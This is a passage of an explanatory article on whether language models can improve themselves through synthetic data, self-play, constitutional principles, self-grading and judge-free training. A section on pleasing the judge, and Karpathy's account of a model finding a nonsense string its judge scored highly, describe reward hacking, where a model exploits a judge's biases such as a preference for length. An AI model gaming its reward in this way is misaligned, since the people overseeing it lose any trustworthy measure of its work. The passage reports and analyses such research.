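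The method is nearly self-contained. Its main outside component was a small, separately trained model that measured how similar two documents were, and Yang and colleagues think the pretrained model could eventually do this itself. They ran only one round, so the result supports the weakest version of Amodei's claim, that a model can exceed its seed material. It does not show whether the process can continue.

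### How much synthetic text to add

More synthetic text helped only up to a point. When Yang and colleagues trained on 200 billion tokens in total, they tried up to 100 billion synthetic tokens, and most question-answering scores peaked at around 75 billion (37.5 per cent). With a trillion tokens in total, 125 billion synthetic tokens (12.5 per cent) worked better than 250 billion on every benchmark but one. The best proportion tested was three times as high in the smaller experiment, but the larger one tried only two amounts of synthetic text.

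Errors in the synthetic text are one likely reason for the limit. A language model checked samples and found factual errors in 15.1 per cent of the synthetic documents from the smaller experiment and 8.7 per cent of those from the larger one, compared with 1.8 per cent of real documents. In the smaller experiment, a quarter of the synthetic documents were about a different subject from the document that prompted them, which fell to 7.8 per cent with the larger dataset. Mixing in real data limits the damage, as it did in the experiments on model collapse.

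Rephrasing stays closer to the source than bootstrapping. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) tests it by replacing 33, 67 or 100 per cent of ordinary web text with one kind of synthetic text, such as questions and answers or textbook-style writing. It repeats the comparison on models with about 100 million to 3 billion weights. This range matters because the best proportion for a small model may not suit a large one.

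The proportions of synthetic data that different studies report are not always comparable, because a stream called "synthetic" can include real text. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), a model rewrites each web document several times in the style of a Wikipedia article. Training draws on two streams, one with only real documents and the other with the rewritten versions and another copy of the originals. A real document averages 1,243 tokens and a rewritten one 708, so with eight versions of each document, about 18 per cent of the "synthetic" stream is real text. If half of the training data comes from that stream, 41 per cent of the total is synthetic.

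The same study varies the number of rewrites per document and, for each number, trains the best 300-million-weight model it can, assuming unlimited computation. This distinguishes two possible reasons for a plateau: the model trained too little on the new versions, or it had nothing more to learn from them.

### What rewriting cannot supply

Rewriting can make connections explicit and present a fact in many forms, but it can't supply a fact that is missing from both the source text and the generator. Suppose a machine's manual doesn't give its maximum safe temperature. If the generator learned the figure from another document during pretraining, the synthetic text could include it. If not, the text will either omit the figure or contain a guess, and nothing in the process would distinguish a correct guess from a wrong one.

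Made-up details can look convincing. In one of the bootstrapped documents, an article about glue named the wrong founder of the Nordic Swan Ecolabel, an environmental certificate, and gave the wrong requirement for renewable content. Rewriting that article a thousand times would repeat the errors, and a model trained on the rewrites could learn them. To catch the errors, somebody would have to check the claims against another source, which would be new outside information.

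Facts also change. If the manufacturer revises the manual, a search system can use the new version as soon as someone adds it to the collection, but a model that learned the old manual from synthetic text would need new synthetic text and more training.

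## Tasks that no program can score

AlphaGo Zero, AlphaProof and R1-Zero all trained on tasks that a program could score. No program can compute whether a letter of condolence is tactful or a business plan is sensible, so a model that practises such tasks needs another kind of judge. Experiments with the board game Diplomacy showed that even an exact score is sometimes not enough when success depends on how other people behave.

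### Diplomacy: exact rules and unwritten conventions

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for a map of Europe with 34 supply centres, and anyone who controls 18 of them wins. The players write their orders at the same time and then reveal them. A unit can move, stay where it is or support another unit, including an opponent's. If the game ends in a draw, each player's score is

(own centres)² / (sum of every player's centres squared)

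The rules therefore give an exact result, as they do in Go. In the "no-press" version that researchers use, players can't talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA from random weights, without any human games. They started with a two-player version, France against Austria. A Diplomacy player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders, too many to list, so one network suggests promising combinations and another estimates their outcomes. DORA then calculates how often to play each one so that the opponent gains nothing by changing strategy. It also tries small changes to the best combinations, which can find moves the first network would not have suggested.

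After about a week of training on 192 graphics processors, DORA scored 78 per cent, corrected for luck, over 26 games against top human players. Like KataGo, it still had weaknesses, and a program trained only to beat DORA won 90.5 per cent of their games.

The results were different in the seven-player game. The table shows one program's average score against six copies of another. If all seven players were equally strong, each would average 14.3 per cent. SearchBot is an earlier program that learned from human games.

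| One copy of | Six copies of | Score of the single copy |
|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| A program that began with human games, then used self-play | SearchBot | 36.3% |

DORA dominated when its copies filled the board, but it was below average among programs that played like people. It even did badly among copies of a version trained the same way but with different random numbers.

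In a game like Go, idealised self-play would find a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but this isn't guaranteed when players need each other's help. Suppose A and B want to take a province from C, and taking it requires one unit to attack and another to support.

| | B attacks | B supports A |
|---|---|---|
| **A attacks** | The attacks block each other | A takes the province |
| **A supports B** | B takes the province | Nothing happens |

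Both successful arrangements are stable once everyone expects them, and the rules don't favour either. Self-play settles on one by chance. If people use the other, the program will keep failing with them, however long it trains. Language is the clearest case, since programs that learned to cooperate by exchanging messages would almost certainly not end up using English.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, dealt with this by anchoring self-play to human games. They first trained a network τ to imitate human players. In self-play, each simulated player then chooses a strategy π that maximises

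expected score − λ × KL(π, τ)

where the KL term measures how far the strategy departs from human play. The probability of a combination of orders a ends up proportional to

τ(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ)

where Q(a) is its expected score. This has the same form as the formula for sharpening a language model. With λ = 0.1, orders that add 0.01 to the expected score become only about 10 per cent more likely relative to the others. With λ = 0.0001, the factor is e¹⁰⁰, so the player nearly always chooses the best orders. The resulting program, Diplodocus, assumes that its opponents include players of both kinds, but chooses its own orders with a very small λ.

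In a tournament of 200 games, each with one program and six people, two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third among the 43 participants who played at least five games. DORA ranked 32nd. The two versions of Diplodocus had average scores of 26 and 27 per cent, far above DORA's 13 per cent, but the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people.

The human games contained people's conventions, which no amount of computation could have derived from the rules. A program could also have learned these conventions by playing against people, but then the outside information would have come from their moves.

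### Constitutional AI: principles in place of labels

What people consider harmful is also partly a matter of convention. Developers usually teach it to a chatbot through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of answers, a network called a preference model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions become the reward. This typically takes tens of thousands of comparisons. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced people's comparisons about harm with roughly ten written principles, called a constitution.

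The first stage produces examples of better answers.

1. A model that people have trained only to be helpful receives a request designed to provoke a harmful answer, such as how to get into a neighbour's wifi, and usually complies.
2. An instruction based on one of the principles asks the model to point out what is harmful in its answer. The model writes a critique and then a revised answer.
3. The process repeats with other principles, drawn at random.
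4. The researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on the final revisions.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful request, and a model chooses the one that better fits a principle. The researchers train a preference model on these choices and human judgements of helpfulness, and it supplies the reward for reinforcement learning.

Crowdworkers found the result less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels of harm. They had instructions to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. This probably favoured the new method, because one of its aims was to avoid evasion, which the older human labels had rewarded. The largest models had 52 billion weights.

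Ten principles were enough because pretraining had already taught the judge most of what it needed. In an earlier test with 221 pairs of answers, language models picked the more helpful, honest and harmless answer well over 90 per cent of the time. Bai and colleagues added 217 harder pairs and found that the largest models approached the accuracy of preference models trained on several hundred thousand human comparisons. A principle that tells a model to avoid toxic answers is useful only because pretraining has taught the model what people call toxic. People also supplied all the judgements of helpfulness and wrote nearly a quarter of the harmful requests. A pretrained model generated the rest of the requests from those examples.

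Bai and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and write that such a small number of bits deserves careful study. A badly worded principle would affect every judgement based on it, whereas one careless label among tens of thousands does little damage.

Anthropic has since moved from a list of separate principles to a longer document that explains its reasons. When it published this constitution in January 2026, it said that Claude uses the text to generate several kinds of synthetic training data, including conversations in which the constitution is relevant, answers that fit it, and rankings of possible answers. The constitution is seed material in Amodei's sense, but Anthropic gave no figures in the announcement for how much Claude improved from this training.

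### Self-rewarding models

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, let a model grade its own answers to ordinary requests. They began by fine-tuning Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 grading examples. The model had written the grading examples itself, but the researchers kept only those that ranked answers in the same order as people had.

For each new request, the model wrote four answers and scored each of them three times out of five, with points for qualities such as relevance and clarity. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores formed a training pair. The researchers then used *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which makes the preferred answer w more probable relative to the rejected answer l by reducing the loss

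−log σ(β × [log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))])

Here π is the model's current probability for an answer, π₀ is its probability before this training, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start, π equals π₀, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of w and halves that of l, the loss falls to 0.63.

The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.94 per cent after the first fine-tuning to 15.38 per cent after one round of self-grading and 20.44 per cent after two. Its grading also improved. However, GPT-4 judged the comparisons, and model judges tend to favour long answers, so later studies use a version of the test that corrects for length.

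The model did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues take this as a sign that the method mainly helps the model use what it already knows, and they expect the effect to level off in practice. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also reports that existing self-rewarding methods do poorly at mathematics, and has the model judge individual steps of a solution instead.

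### G-Zero: learning from the effect of a hint

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, removed the judge altogether. A proposer writes a request and a short hint. The solver first answers without the hint, and a program then measures how much less probable that answer becomes once the solver has seen the hint:

δ = (1/T) Σ [log p(token without the hint) − log p(token with the hint)]

where the sum covers the T tokens of the answer. Suppose the request is for a resignation letter and the hint is to thank the manager for a particular project. If the hint lowers the probability of a typical token in the original letter from 0.50 to 0.40, δ is about 0.22. An easy request or an empty hint should leave δ near zero, so the proposer earns more for requests that the solver would answer differently with help.

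The solver then writes a second answer with the hint, and DPO trains it to prefer that answer even when it doesn't have the hint. Training uses only the half of the pairs with the lowest δ, partly because a large change may mean that the hint revealed the answer.

Two rounds of training raised the average score of Qwen3-8B-Base from 33.95 to 35.43 per cent and that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 42.77 to 43.90 per cent. Four of the seven scores in each average come from versions of the same instruction-following test, so the averages are weak evidence of performance on open-ended work. On general requests, Llama's win rate rose from 24.12 to 27.86 per cent, but Qwen's fell from 8.94 to 8.47 per cent. Qwen gained most on AIME 2025, from 7.19 to 12.40 per cent, although mathematics made up less than a tenth of its training pairs. This suggests that training on advice and writing helped somewhat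 with mathematics, unless the model just got better at using ability it already had.

The weakness of δ is that it measures whether a hint changed the answer, not whether the hint improved it. A confident but false hint could change an answer as much as a true one. The paper proves that the solver gets close to the best possible behaviour, but the proof assumes a simplified form of training in which the hinted answers are mostly better, and nothing in the loop checks whether they are.

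### J-Zero: training the judge as well

*J-Zero* keeps a judge but retrains it in every iteration. The proposer gets more reward when the judge scores the solver's answers low, and the solver gets more when the scores are high. Training the judge on its own scores would reinforce its mistakes, so it is trained on two kinds of pairs whose ranking the researchers assume in advance.

- *The solver's answer over the proposer's.* Both models answer the same request, but only the solver has trained to answer well.
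- *An assembled answer over a direct one.* The proposer splits a request into three to five easier parts, the solver answers each part, and the proposer combines the results. The judge learns to prefer this to the answer the solver wrote in one go.

Claude Opus 4.8 checked those assumptions. In the first iteration, it preferred the solver's answer over the proposer's in 87.9 per cent of pairs, but it preferred the assembled answer over the direct one in only 21.1 per cent. Training used equal numbers of both kinds of pair, so by Claude's judgement only about 55 per cent of the judge's first labels were right. From the fourth iteration, Claude preferred the assembled answer more than half the time, and later 70 to 80 per cent of the time.

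The next table compares scores on tests with and without checkable answers. In the third row, the judge stayed frozen.

| Qwen3-4B-Base | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.91 | 9.58 |
| R-Zero | 49.64 | 12.66 |
| J-Zero, frozen judge | 52.72 | 16.37 |
| J-Zero, judge retrained | 54.38 | 20.81 |

When the judge was retrained, scores rose through all ten iterations, while with a frozen judge they levelled off after about three. This is good evidence that a fixed judge can limit a loop's progress. But the frozen judge alone produced about 80 per cent of the gain on checkable tasks and 60 per cent on open-ended ones. That judge was Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing 8-billion-weight model that had already learned to predict preferences from data curated by people and AI, so it was not built from "zero data". Much of J-Zero's improvement is therefore closer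 to distillation from the judge than to self-improvement.

The starting model matters too. Qwen3-4B-Base had not been fine-tuned as an assistant, so it had a lot of ordinary good behaviour to learn. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had already been fine-tuned that way, and it gained only 1.89 points on checkable tasks and 0.35 on open-ended ones. *J-Zero* tested G-Zero on the same Llama model and found that both scores fell slightly. In all these comparisons, other language models graded the open-ended tests, so those scores may share some of the judge's faults.

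### Learning to please the judge

A model judge's score mixes the quality of an answer with the judge's own errors, and training rewards both. If quality and error are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, and a loop picks the highest-scoring of several answers, on average half of that answer's apparent advantage comes from error. Yuan and colleagues averaged three scores per answer, which reduces random error. But averaging can't remove a consistent preference, such as one for long answers, and the model will learn to exploit it, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

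*Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists several consistent faults in model judges, which can be biased, favour models similar to themselves and occasionally invent criteria. Favouring similar models is a particular problem when a model grades its own work. DeepSeek had a related problem with R1, so it used preference scores only briefly.

A system without a judge can still be gamed, because any measure can have shortcuts. In G-Zero, a proposer could raise δ with a very long hint, so Huang and colleagues subtract a penalty of 0.03 for every 100 characters beyond 200. A 500-character hint loses 0.09, which is more than the average δ of any category of request in the final training data. They also discard pairs in which the preferred answer is more than 2.5 times as long as the other, repeats itself heavily or copies the start of the request. These rules are also outside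 information, because each blocks a shortcut that the researchers knew about.

*J-Zero* provides some evidence that retraining a judge can make it less likely to favour an answer for its style alone. On a separate test of judges, the judge's accuracy rose from 85.08 to 89.85 per cent on pairs in which the better answer was the plainer one. The retrained judge still gets about one in ten of these pairs wrong, and a solver trained against it for long enough is strongly rewarded for finding such mistakes.

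### How far the Go case extends

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, argue in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI systems should act in the world over long periods and learn from the measured consequences. A system that gives health advice could learn from a user's sleep and heart rate, for example, and a tutoring system from exam results. They think training on human data can't take a model far beyond what people know. Rewards based on people's opinions of an answer have the same limit, they argue, because people can't reward an idea whose value they don't recognise. In 2026 Silver left Google DeepMind to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London start-up that pursues this approach.

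Their best evidence is AlphaGo Zero, along with AlphaProof, which went far beyond the human proofs it was trained on by learning from whether Lean accepted its own. Learning from measured consequences would also address the failure in Diplomacy, since a program that played enough games with people could learn their conventions from the results. But real-world results often arrive slowly. AlphaGo Zero could finish millions of games in days, whereas a tutoring system that learns from exam results has to wait for the exam, however many processors it has. Someone also has to choose what to measure, and a poor choice can reward bad advice, such as recommending sedatives to increase hours of sleep.

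Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) defends a stronger claim about a period in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their own software faster and faster. The essay accepts that better training data becomes harder to get once the systems surpass human experts. Until then, developers can pay experts for demonstrations or build tasks from software that people have written. After that, the systems have to create the data themselves, by thinking for longer or by setting problems that are easier to check than to solve.

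The essay argues that this slows every step but does not prevent acceleration. Suppose three successive improvements would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months. If each takes 50 per cent longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so each still takes half as long as the last. The argument depends on the slowdown staying constant. If good answers became harder to recognise as systems improved, and the time multiplier doubled at each step, from 1.5 to 3 to 6, each improvement would take 18 months.

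For tasks outside AI research, Forethought's argument relies on new learning methods that need far fewer examples. Forethought points out that a network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm mastered both. Similarly, the transformer was first built for text and now also handles images and sound. This is good evidence that learning methods carry over between subjects. But AlphaZero had exact rules for every game it learned. DORA, which used a broadly similar method, beat top players in two-player Diplomacy but failed among human-like players in the full game, where it needed to know things the rules didn't cover.

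In the essay's scenario, 1,000 people in each job record their work for four months, which gives a system about 300 years of experience per job. The essay does not claim that a little information would be enough. It also says that skills learned through reinforcement learning still carry over to new tasks only to a limited degree, and that a lack of data might significantly delay the automation of AI research.

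Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, raised two practical objections in an October 2025 interview with Patel. He said that a single verdict on a long attempt rewards every step in it, including the mistakes, so the model learns very little from a lot of work. He also said that model judges become unreliable under sustained training, and described a run in which the reward suddenly became almost perfect because the model had found a nonsense string that the judge scored highly. He warned separately that a model's samples look reasonable one at a time but cover only a small part of what it could write, which is the loss of variety found in model collapse. Karpathy still regarded reinforcement learning as better than what came before it, and the gains of R1-Zero and AlphaProof support that view.

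Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who left Meta to start a company that builds models of the physical world, objects to starting from a language model. He has long argued that language models will not reach human-level intelligence, because text leaves out most of what people learn by seeing and acting. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest language models get from text. He also argues that a system should learn mainly by predicting what it will observe, because rewards carry too little information.

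The count of bits per verdict supports LeCun on the second point, but AlphaGo Zero is a counterexample to any general rule because its search provides detailed feedback. LeCun's estimate for a child also measures the amount of data, not how much of it is useful. LeCun, Silver and Sutton agree that human text is not enough and that systems need far more information from the world. They disagree about how much of the learning can come from rewards.
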